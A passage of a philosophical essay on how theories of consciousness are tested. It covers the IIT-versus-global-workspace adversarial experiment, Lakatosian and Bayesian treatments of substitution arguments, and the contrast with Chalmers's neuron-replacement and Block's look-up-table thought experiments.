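| IIT | Areas at the back stay synchronised as long as the image lasts | No |
| Global workspace | Prefrontal and visual areas briefly synchronise | Not on the planned measure, but on a second, exploratory one |

The researchers trained a computer program to identify images from the recordings, to find out where the brain carried information about them. The program told faces from objects more than 95 per cent of the time using electrodes at the back of the brain, and about 70 per cent of the time using prefrontal electrodes. It could also tell which way a face was turned with about 95 per cent accuracy from the back, but not from the prefrontal electrodes. With magnetic recordings from the prefrontal cortex, its accuracy was 35 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for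 guessing, and that signal may have leaked in from the back of the brain.

IIT's successes were also limited. Only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image was shown, though that was enough to meet the criteria everyone had agreed on in advance.

Both sides responded by questioning auxiliary assumptions. Supporters of IIT pointed out that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so the study could have missed the synchrony. They also suggested that the researchers had looked for it at the wrong frequency. Ferrante and colleagues accept that coverage was thin, but think their study is the best test of the prediction so far.

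*GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, a reply defending global workspace theory, notes that ignition did occur after the image appeared, at the expected time and whether or not the image mattered for the task. It also argues that the study could not test the theory's central claims, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because every image was clearly visible. A second Cogitate experiment compares seen with unseen images, and Radboud University has reported that the consortium was analysing the results.

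This reply leaves the missing second burst unexplained. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige argue that insensitive equipment can't be the reason, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared. People may not have noticed the image disappear. The protocol that Melloni and colleagues published before the results predicted the second burst only if the person consciously detected the change. So supporters didn't invent this condition to explain the failure, but the missing burst still counted against the theory under the agreed criteria.

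The predictions of global workspace theory have since changed. In the 2026 protocol for monkeys and mice, Gibbons and colleagues write that a burst at the end is "not a direct prediction" of the theory, and the theory can pass the timing test without one. The 2023 protocol allowed prefrontal activity to die away while a person still saw the image, with the information stored silently, but according to the new protocol, the workspace actively maintains the information for as long as the experience lasts.

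### Is the research programme degenerating?

Lakatos expected scientists to behave like this. In his view, they work within research programmes, each with a core they protect and a belt of auxiliary assumptions they revise when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if the revisions lead to new predictions and some of these come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. The silent-storage revision could be progressive if researchers find the lasting activity that the new version requires.

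Kleiner and Hoel argue that switching to Lakatos's standard doesn't help, because Lakatos still relied on failed predictions to tell good programmes from bad ones. Their theorem shows that, under independence, the theory is wrong about some system for every inference procedure that researchers accept. They conclude that any research programme built on such a theory must be degenerating.

This conclusion does not follow from Lakatos's definition. Whether a programme is degenerating depends on what its members predict over the years and how often they are right, which a theorem about possible systems cannot settle. Newton's programme continued to produce successful predictions during the more than fifty years when Mercury's orbit was an unexplained exception. Similarly, if researchers used the ignition theory to predict that a new drug would stop people from seeing masked words, and it did,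 their programme would have made progress, even though a machine could still answer "yes" without ignition.

Kleiner and Hoel add that some substitution can always falsify any particular prediction of the programme. But the substitution contradicts a prediction about the substitute, so the prediction that a certain participant would see the word on a certain trial may still be correct.

According to Negro, Lakatos also held that only a rival programme can displace a degenerating one. The theorem doesn't help in choosing a rival, because it applies equally to every minimally informative theory with independent data. A theory that avoids the theorem through strict dependence makes no risky predictions, so it does worse by Lakatos's standard.

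Kleiner and Hoel have a better case against supporters who respond to a substitution by adding that only human reports count. This protects the theory's core but leaves it with fewer testable claims. Lakatos would regard the change as degenerating unless it also led to new predictions. Usher and colleagues proposed a test that disrupts recurrent processing in people, and it does test a new prediction, but that prediction comes from the theory and not from the restriction to humans.

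Lakatos came to accept that a fact known for years can count as a new prediction, and so support a theory, as long as theorists did not use it to build the theory. Einstein's theory of gravity gained support from Mercury's orbit in this way. Negro applies the idea to people who lose their cerebellum and remain conscious. Supporters of IIT often present these cases as something a theory of consciousness has to explain, so the cases give IIT little extra support. Recurrent processing theory also explains them, because the cerebellum has mostly feed-forward connections, though nobody designed that theory to explain them.

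The reverse is true of an experiment by George Sperling. People who briefly saw a grid of letters could usually name only four or five of them, but they could name almost all the letters in any one row if a cue indicated that row just after the grid disappeared. Lamme cites this result as a reason for proposing recurrent processing theory, whereas nobody developed IIT to explain it. A substitute's report is not a new fact for any theory, because the builder designed the substitute to give it.

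### Ten trials and a copy

Bayesian confirmation makes this last point precise. For two theories T₁ and T₂ and some evidence E, Bayes' theorem gives

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)].

The left side is the odds of one theory against the other after the evidence, and the first ratio on the right is the odds before it. The second ratio measures how much better one theory predicted the evidence than the other.

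Suppose that the ignition theory gives a probability of 0.9 to the answer a participant goes on to give, and a rival gives it 0.5. If the participant answers as expected on ten independent trials, the odds change by a factor of

(0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰ = 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357.

Someone who began with even odds should now be more than 99.7 per cent confident in the ignition theory, if these are the only two candidates. With nine expected answers and one unexpected one, the factor would be 1.8⁹ × (0.1 / 0.5), or about 40. That is nine times weaker than the support from ten expected answers, but it doesn't refute the theory. With five expected and five unexpected answers, the odds would be about 165 to 1 against it.

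Probabilities can also show how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory and how much in its auxiliary assumptions. Suppose a researcher gives IIT a 50 per cent chance of being true and the electrodes a 60 per cent chance of being able to detect the synchrony it predicts. For simplicity, assume that synchrony will be detected if IIT is true and the electrodes are adequate, and not otherwise. After the negative result, the probability of IIT falls from 50 to 29 per cent, and the probability that the electrodes were adequate falls from 60 to 43 per cent. If the researcher had been 95 per cent sure of the electrodes, the probability of IIT would have fallen to about 5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why supporters of IIT and the consortium disagree about how much the same result matters.

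Now suppose that a feed-forward copy of the participant, built to give the same answers, takes the same ten trials. Supporters of the ignition theory and of its rival both give those answers a probability of 1. The ratio is 1¹⁰ = 1, so the odds stay the same, however many trials are run.

These answers also don't tell us whether the copy sees anything. A "yes" is evidence that the copy sees the word only if a "yes" is more likely when it does than when it doesn't, and the builder has made the answer certain in both cases. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if its result is likely when a hypothesis is true and unlikely when it is false, so asking the copy is not a severe test at all. Negro's example of a severe test is the 1919 measurement of starlight passing the Sun. The light should bend by 1.75 arc seconds according to Einstein's theory and by 0.87 according to Newton's.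 The two expeditions measured 1.98 and 1.61, both closer to Einstein's figure.

A Bayesian could still give the substitution some weight before any trials. The ignition theory, taken as a universal law, implies that the copy sees nothing. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that anything behaving exactly like a person has experiences can therefore give the theory a probability of at most 20 per cent. This counts against the theory, but because of a prior belief about behaviour and experience, not because of anything the copy has done.

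### What the human trials take for granted

The figure of 357 also depends on an assumption about how people's answers relate to their experiences. The ignition theory predicts that the participant sees the word, and we need this assumption to predict that they will answer "yes".

Suppose people's answers match their experience on 90 per cent of trials. If there is ignition, the ignition theory implies that the participant saw the word, so the probability of a "yes" is 0.9. Suppose that on the rival theory ignition has nothing to do with seeing, and the participant has an even chance of having seen the word. The probability of a "yes" is then

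0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

If people's answers had no connection with their experience, both theories would give every answer a probability of 0.5. The ten successes would then leave the odds between the theories unchanged, just as the copy's answers do.

We don't have to be certain of the connection, though. If we think there is a 50 per cent chance that answers match experience as described and a 50 per cent chance that they are unrelated to it, the ten successes still multiply the odds by about 179. This assumes much less than the first theorem's premise that a report means the same in every system that gives it.

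The similarity between human brains is a reason to accept the connection in people, but the ten trials can't test it because they contain only recordings and answers.

Even with the connection in place, the trials can't decide between the ignition theory and the theory that experience begins with early feedback and ignition only enables people to report it. Causal closure leaves this kind of dispute open. Both theories make a "yes" 90 per cent likely after ignition, so ten successes leave the odds between them unchanged.

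### From humans to other systems

If the ignition theory does well in people, we might use abduction to extend it to systems whose reports we can't trust. The blog essay *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails* gives the example of a corgi. Suppose researchers find that all human reports of experience depend heavily on one kind of brain circuit, and that corgis have this circuit too. According to the essay, this would be good evidence that corgis have experiences. We couldn't prove that they do, just as we can't prove that the future will resemble the past.

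Kleiner and Hoel object that anyone who relies on human data alone has to accept a theory's implication that an animal is not in pain, even when the animal seems to be. The objection is fair if human data always override animal behaviour. But someone who weighs evidence can let the animal's behaviour lower the probability of the theory, by an amount that depends on how likely the behaviour would be without pain.

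The feed-forward copy is a harder case than the corgi. Compare the claim that every system needs ignition to see the word with the claim that humans need it and machines can see without it. Both give a human answer the same probability, so ten human trials change the odds between them by a factor of

(0.9 / 0.9)¹⁰ = 1.

The copy's answers also leave the odds unchanged. Neither kind of trial gives evidence for one claim over the other, so substitutions remain a problem when evidence is weighed instead of used to refute.

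A supporter of abduction can argue that one law for all systems is simpler than separate laws for humans and machines, but this doesn't favour a law based on mechanism over one based on function. The claim that any system sees the word if it processes and reports it as people do is also a single law, and it has the opposite consequence for the copy. Both laws fit the human data because the mechanism and the function occur together in ordinary human brains. The laws probably also agree about the corgi, which shares much of our anatomy and some of our behaviour. Abduction from humans is therefore most reliable for systems about which the good explanations of human experience agree. To extend it to the copy, researchers would have to separate mechanism from function in people, for instance by disrupting ignition in someone who could still use and describe the word normally.

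The essay argues that the more properties an unknown liquid shares with water, the less probable it is that the two differ in some undiscovered way. This reasoning applies poorly to a copy that shares all of a person's behaviour, because we already know how the copy differs from the person, and its builder chose the shared properties. Similarly, a chemist who had adjusted a liquid until it passed every test on a list would learn little from its passing.

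### Keeping score across experiments

Several researchers want to replace pass-or-fail verdicts with a running count of the evidence. *Quantifying empirical support for theories of consciousness* (Kirkeby-Hinrup, 2024) sketches a way to measure the findings that supporters cite for each theory, as a basis for inference to the best explanation. *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration* (Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston, 2023) proposes that rival camps running joint experiments turn their theories into statistical models and score those models on a common scale as results come in. A study can then be worth running even if it won't settle the dispute.

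The Intrepid consortium already plans to use this method. It is comparing IIT with two theories based on predictive processing and has registered each side's predictions in advance. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes one of its experiments, which tests IIT's prediction that differences in how neurons are connected distort people's experience of space, even where the neurons are inactive. IIT also makes the closely related prediction that inactive neurons can contribute to consciousness, which Negro calls bold because no other neuroscientific theory makes it. If the experiment finds the distortion, the odds should shift considerably towards IIT, since its rivals have no particular reason to expect it.

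Gibbons and colleagues also use Bayesian methods in their study of monkeys and mice, but for a narrower purpose. They plan to collect data until the evidence for or against each expected effect reaches a ratio of ten to one. This ratio compares two claims about the brain, for example that prefrontal activity does or does not carry information about an image, rather than the theories themselves. Suppose this information is 90 per cent likely to be there if global workspace theory is true and 60 per cent likely if IIT is, since IIT allows the prefrontal cortex to contribute to some experiences. Even if the researchers became certain that the information was there, the odds would move towards global workspace theory by a factor of only 1.5.

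## How do substitution arguments differ from neuron replacement arguments?

Philosophers separated mechanism from function in thought experiments long before Kleiner and Hoel wrote. In the best-known one, a surgeon replaces someone's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, and the person goes on talking as before. As in a substitution, the reports stay the same while the inside of the head changes. But the surgeon also preserves how the brain's parts affect one another, which a substitution need not do. The neuron replacement argument also has a different aim, which is to find out what experience depends on, whether or not anyone can test the answer.

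### Pipes, chips and a nation

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running the right program is not enough to give a machine intentionality, which means having thoughts about something. The machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's. He noted that one could build a given organisation out of water pipes, and thought the pipes clearly would not be conscious.

In *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, Pylyshyn (1980) objected that Searle's view ties intentionality to a particular material, because it allows two functionally identical systems to differ in their causal powers. His example was a brain in which chips gradually replace the cells, each chip having the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. If Searle is right, the person will keep talking normally but at some point stop meaning anything by it.

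*Troubles with Functionalism* (Block, 1978) uses a nation instead of chips. The example relies on a machine table, which lists an output and a next state for every combination of state and input. A drinks machine that charges ten cents needs two states, one for waiting for ten cents and one for having received five. Block supposes that a far larger table describes a person, and gives each of a billion people in China a radio and one line of the table. One person might press a certain button and change the current state from G to M whenever the state is G and a certain input arrives. Satellites display the current state to everyone. For an hour, the nation controls an artificial body just as the person's brain would. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be this system, and so doubts that the right functional states are enough for qualia, the felt qualities of experience.

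In Block's version, no citizen of this nation plays the part of a neuron, although people often describe the citizens that way. The nation has one global state, which the satellites display, so it matches the brain only at the FSA level.

Another of Block's examples is closer to gradual replacement. Travellers reach a region of space where tiny people fly ships that behave exactly like electrons and protons. After a few years of eating and breathing there, the travellers consist mostly of these ships. Block thinks they would feel pain as before, because the electrochemical workings of their synapses haven't changed. So Block accepts that pain can survive a complete change of material, as long as the change happens below the level at which neurons work.

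### Fading qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses gradual replacement to defend a principle of organisational invariance. The principle holds that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has the same experiences, whatever it is made of. A functional organisation specifies how many components there are, which states each can be in, and how each component's next state and the system's outputs depend on the current states and inputs. Chalmers calls two systems functional isomorphs if they share an organisation and are in corresponding states.

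The argument starts by assuming the opposite, that Chalmers has a silicon isomorph, Robot, with no experience.

1. A surgeon replaces one of Chalmers's neurons with a chip that does the same job, then a neighbouring neuron, and so on until the whole brain is silicon.
2. The organisation stays the same at every step, and so does the behaviour.
3. The first system is conscious and the last is not, so somewhere along the way experience either vanishes suddenly or fades.
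4. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules, can switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like this.
5. If it fades, there is an intermediate system, Joe, who sees a pale pink where Chalmers would see bright red. Joe says, and sincerely judges, that the red is vivid. He is rational and attentive, but he is wrong about everything he experiences.
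6. This is implausible, so experience probably doesn't fade, and Robot is conscious after all.

Chalmers presents this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. He accepts that some people, such as blind patients who insist they can see, are badly mistaken about their experience, but points out that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle describes the patient differently. As the chips go in, the patient goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. This patient has true beliefs that no longer affect behaviour. Chalmers replies that nothing could produce the new beliefs, because the remaining neurons do exactly what they would have done anyway and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a change of belief requires a change in how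 the brain works.

Step 5 is easier to resist. Someone who thinks Robot has no experience already accepts that this organisation can produce confident, false claims about experience. Joe's claims come from the same organisation, so it would not be very surprising if they were false too. Chalmers answers that Joe, unlike Robot, is conscious, and that rational conscious beings are generally right about what they experience. But every such being that we know of has a brain made entirely of neurons, so our evidence for this generalisation doesn't include anyone like Joe.

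### The switch

The fading argument leaves open whether an isomorph might see blue where the original sees red. The systems in between could see intermediate colours, just as bright and varied, and would not be out of touch with their experience in the way Joe is. Chalmers has a second argument for this case.

Suppose a person sees red where their silicon isomorph sees blue, and divide the replacement into ten equal stages. Ten unnoticeable steps can't turn red into blue, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference to the experience, although it changes only a tenth of the brain. Now a surgeon installs the silicon circuit from that stage in the earlier brain as a backup, with a switch. Each time someone flips the switch, the experience changes, say from red to blue and back. Chalmers calls these dancing qualia. The person is looking straight at an apple and notices nothing, because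 flipping the switch doesn't change the brain's organisation. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading qualia, since the change is sudden, large and in full view.

Chalmers acknowledges some gaps in the argument. It doesn't rule out a very slight shift, such as from dark red to a slightly darker red, because ten unnoticeable steps could add up to that. The replaced part must also be small. If the switch replaced half the brain, flipping it might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one.

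Someone could in principle carry out the experiment, but Chalmers sees no point, because we already know that the subject would report a constant red. He adds that the subject would be more convinced than ever, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. This last claim is too strong, because the brain's organisation guarantees the report whether or not the experience changes. The report is therefore not evidence either way, and neither are the answers of a purpose-built copy. The argument depends on how implausible an unnoticed change is to begin with.

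### Block's conversation machine

The neuron replacements in Chalmers's arguments preserve the brain's inner organisation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) describes a machine that preserves only the conversation. Programmers list every hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps basing those remarks on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

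Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its answers belongs to the programmers. Similarly, if a man plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, the brilliance of his chess belongs to them. If the machine can converse sensibly on any subject and still lack intelligence, then intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence, and behaviourism about intelligence is false.

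The machine would be too large to build. Block assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of sentences. Even storing only one reply for each possible series of 50 remarks by the judge would take about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries. Block answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because behaviourists were making a claim about the concept of intelligence.

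Hoel's *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* lists look-up tables among the substitutes, but uses them against theories based on internal workings, not against behaviourism. Block rejects the table's behaviour as evidence of intelligence because of how the table works inside, whereas the formal argument uses that behaviour to challenge a theory about internal workings. Someone who extends Block's verdict from intelligence to experience will say that the experimenter is wrong to trust the table's report, and that a theory on which the table has no experience is right. Block's earlier paper supports this response for imitations in general, since the best explanation of why the nation's artificial body winces is that someone designed it to wince as we do.

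*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's reasoning, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a behaviourist can agree with Block that the machine isn't intelligent. The machine would also be a poor substitute for a person, because an experimenter could detect the difference by talking to it.

### What stays the same

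| | Neuron replacement (Chalmers) | Conversation machine (Block) | Substitution (Kleiner and Hoel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | How the parts affect one another, and so all behaviour | Sensible conversation | The report |
| What changes | The material | The whole way of producing answers | Internal data, enough to change the theory's prediction |
| Gradual? | Yes for fading qualia; a switch for dancing qualia | No | Not required |
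| Role of reports | They would be wrong if experience changed | They mislead about intelligence | They are the evidence of experience |
| What must be possible | Replacement under the laws of nature | The machine, as a matter of logic | A system that could in principle take part in the experiment |
| Conclusion | Experience depends on organisation | Behaviour is not enough for intelligence | The theory is falsified in advance if the data are independent |

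Chalmers's principle does not cover replacing a brain with a look-up table. The table has an entry for each input or history, but nothing in it corresponds to a particular neuron that affects other neurons. An unfolded network has interacting parts, but it has more of them than the original network and lacks the original's feedback. Neither has the same organization as the brain at the level of neurons, so someone can accept the principle and still deny that either is conscious.

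The two tollbooth circuits show why gradual replacement can't bridge this gap. Suppose an engineer replaces the first bit of the feedback circuit with one made of a different material that follows the same rule. The machine still counts to eight. If the engineer instead installs the first bit of the feed-forward circuit, which simply flips with every coin, the hybrid passes through these states:

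000 → 110 → 010 → 101 → 011 → 101 → 011 → …

The mixed circuit goes wrong at the fourth coin, when the original would move to 111. From then on, the mixed circuit alternates between two states and never returns to 000, so the barrier never lifts. The fading argument requires every intermediate system to behave normally, but this one doesn't, even though both complete circuits work.

Chalmers words his principle slightly more broadly than his arguments support. He says that an organisation is fine-grained enough if it determines the system's behaviour. Taken literally, this would allow a description of the whole brain as one component with an enormous number of states, and the principle would then cover Block's nation and both tollbooth circuits. But his arguments work by replacing one part at a time, so they don't support this reading. Chalmers mostly uses the neural level.

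The two kinds of argument overlap in the case of simulations. Chalmers imagines tiny people taking over the neurons' jobs. Fewer and fewer people then do these jobs, keeping a written record of each neuron's state, until one person does them all. He argues that experience survives if the records preserve the causal organisation. A computer that simulates a brain neuron by neuron is a similar case, and it could also be the substitute in a substitution argument against IIT.

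The substitution argument gives no reason besides behaviour to trust the copy's reports, but Chalmers's argument could supply one here. Supporters of IIT can reply that written records don't affect one another, because the person reading them carries out the steps, so the organisation is lost along the way. Block also has doubts about simulations. In the 1981 paper, he describes a robot whose computer calculates what a person's neurons would do and moves the body accordingly, and he suggests that this robot doesn't think either.

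Chalmers's switch may also threaten causal-structure theories in a way that his principle does not. Suppose a surgeon replaces a small recurrent circuit in the visual cortex with an unfolded one that gives the same outputs for the next few seconds. The two circuits are organised differently, but the rest of the brain receives the same signals and so forms the same judgements. If a theory implies that the experience changes, it also implies that the person fails to notice, which Chalmers finds implausible. This reasoning doesn't extend to a completely feed-forward brain, because unfolding each region separately would leave the feedback between regions, and replacing the whole brain at once might create a new person.

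### Would the subject notice?

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, sees nothing absurd in an unnoticed change of this kind. If the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals from the back, introspection could miss a real difference in experience. This fits recurrent processing theory well, since on that theory visual experience doesn't depend on the later steps that lead to a report.

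The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) makes a similar point in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, citing Block's complaint that the replacement argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, experience would change as the chips went in, and the person might not notice, because experience can change without the person experiencing the change. Psychologists have found that people often miss large changes in what is in front of them.

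Chalmers can answer that people usually see such changes once they know where to look, whereas dancing qualia would go unnoticed however closely we attended. He also argues that if unnoticed changes of this size were possible, our own experiences might be dancing all the time, since the molecules in our neurons constantly change. This is a real problem, but a smaller one for recurrent processing theory, on which experience depends on feedback. Feedback does not come and go with every molecular change, so a supporter of the theory has no reason to expect constant dancing.

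A supporter of such a theory must still accept that people's judgements about their experience could stay the same while the experience changed. Kleiner and Hoel's formal model allows this because it assigns experiences to data without requiring a system to be right about its own experience. Chalmers treats this possibility as a reason to reject the theory. His argument therefore relies on a premise about self-knowledge, while the substitution argument relies on one about when an experimenter may trust a report.

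### Can neurons be replaced one at a time?

Seth also doubts that the surgery is possible. Many neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of metabolism, which ties their signals to the chemistry that keeps them alive. Electrical fields and fine timing may matter too. Seth concludes that a brain with silicon parts would probably work and behave differently, in which case there is no reason to expect its experience to stay the same. He thinks the same applies to the switch, and that imagining surgery that the laws of nature probably rule out teaches us little about the actual world.

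Chalmers anticipated part of this objection. If no chip can do a neuron's job, then no silicon isomorph exists, and the objection doesn't refute the principle, which concerns only isomorphs. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, similarly notes that the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can realise the organisation that consciousness requires. But the principle then implies much less about silicon. The case for it is also weaker, because that case relies on the implausibility of Joe's mistakes, and without workable replacements there would be no Joe.

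The dispute depends on which details a replacement has to copy. Chalmers allows components finer than neurons, and would include the brain's supporting cells if they turned out to matter. But the finer the components, the more closely their replacements may have to resemble living tissue. Seth suggests investigating this by measuring whether activity at one level of the brain can be predicted without information about the levels below. If neurons' activity were predictable in this way, chips that copied only that activity would be more plausible replacements.

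Another problem is what counts as a component. Seth cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who points out that if we can divide a system into parts however we like, a bucket of water might briefly have the organisation of a brain. Shiller therefore proposes restrictions, such as requiring each part to play its role through its own causal powers, and doubts that current neural network models meet them. Under such a restriction, a simulation that gave the right answers might still lack the brain's organisation.

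Most of these doubts hardly affect substitution arguments, because a substitute only has to reproduce the reports. A machine can answer "yes" to the masked word without detecting nitric oxide, and building it doesn't require altering a living brain. The doubts matter more when the substitute is a simulation of a particular person. Alex O'Connor's 2026 interview with Seth, *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, argues that a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism. A substitute would need to simulate metabolism only where it affects what the person says or does.
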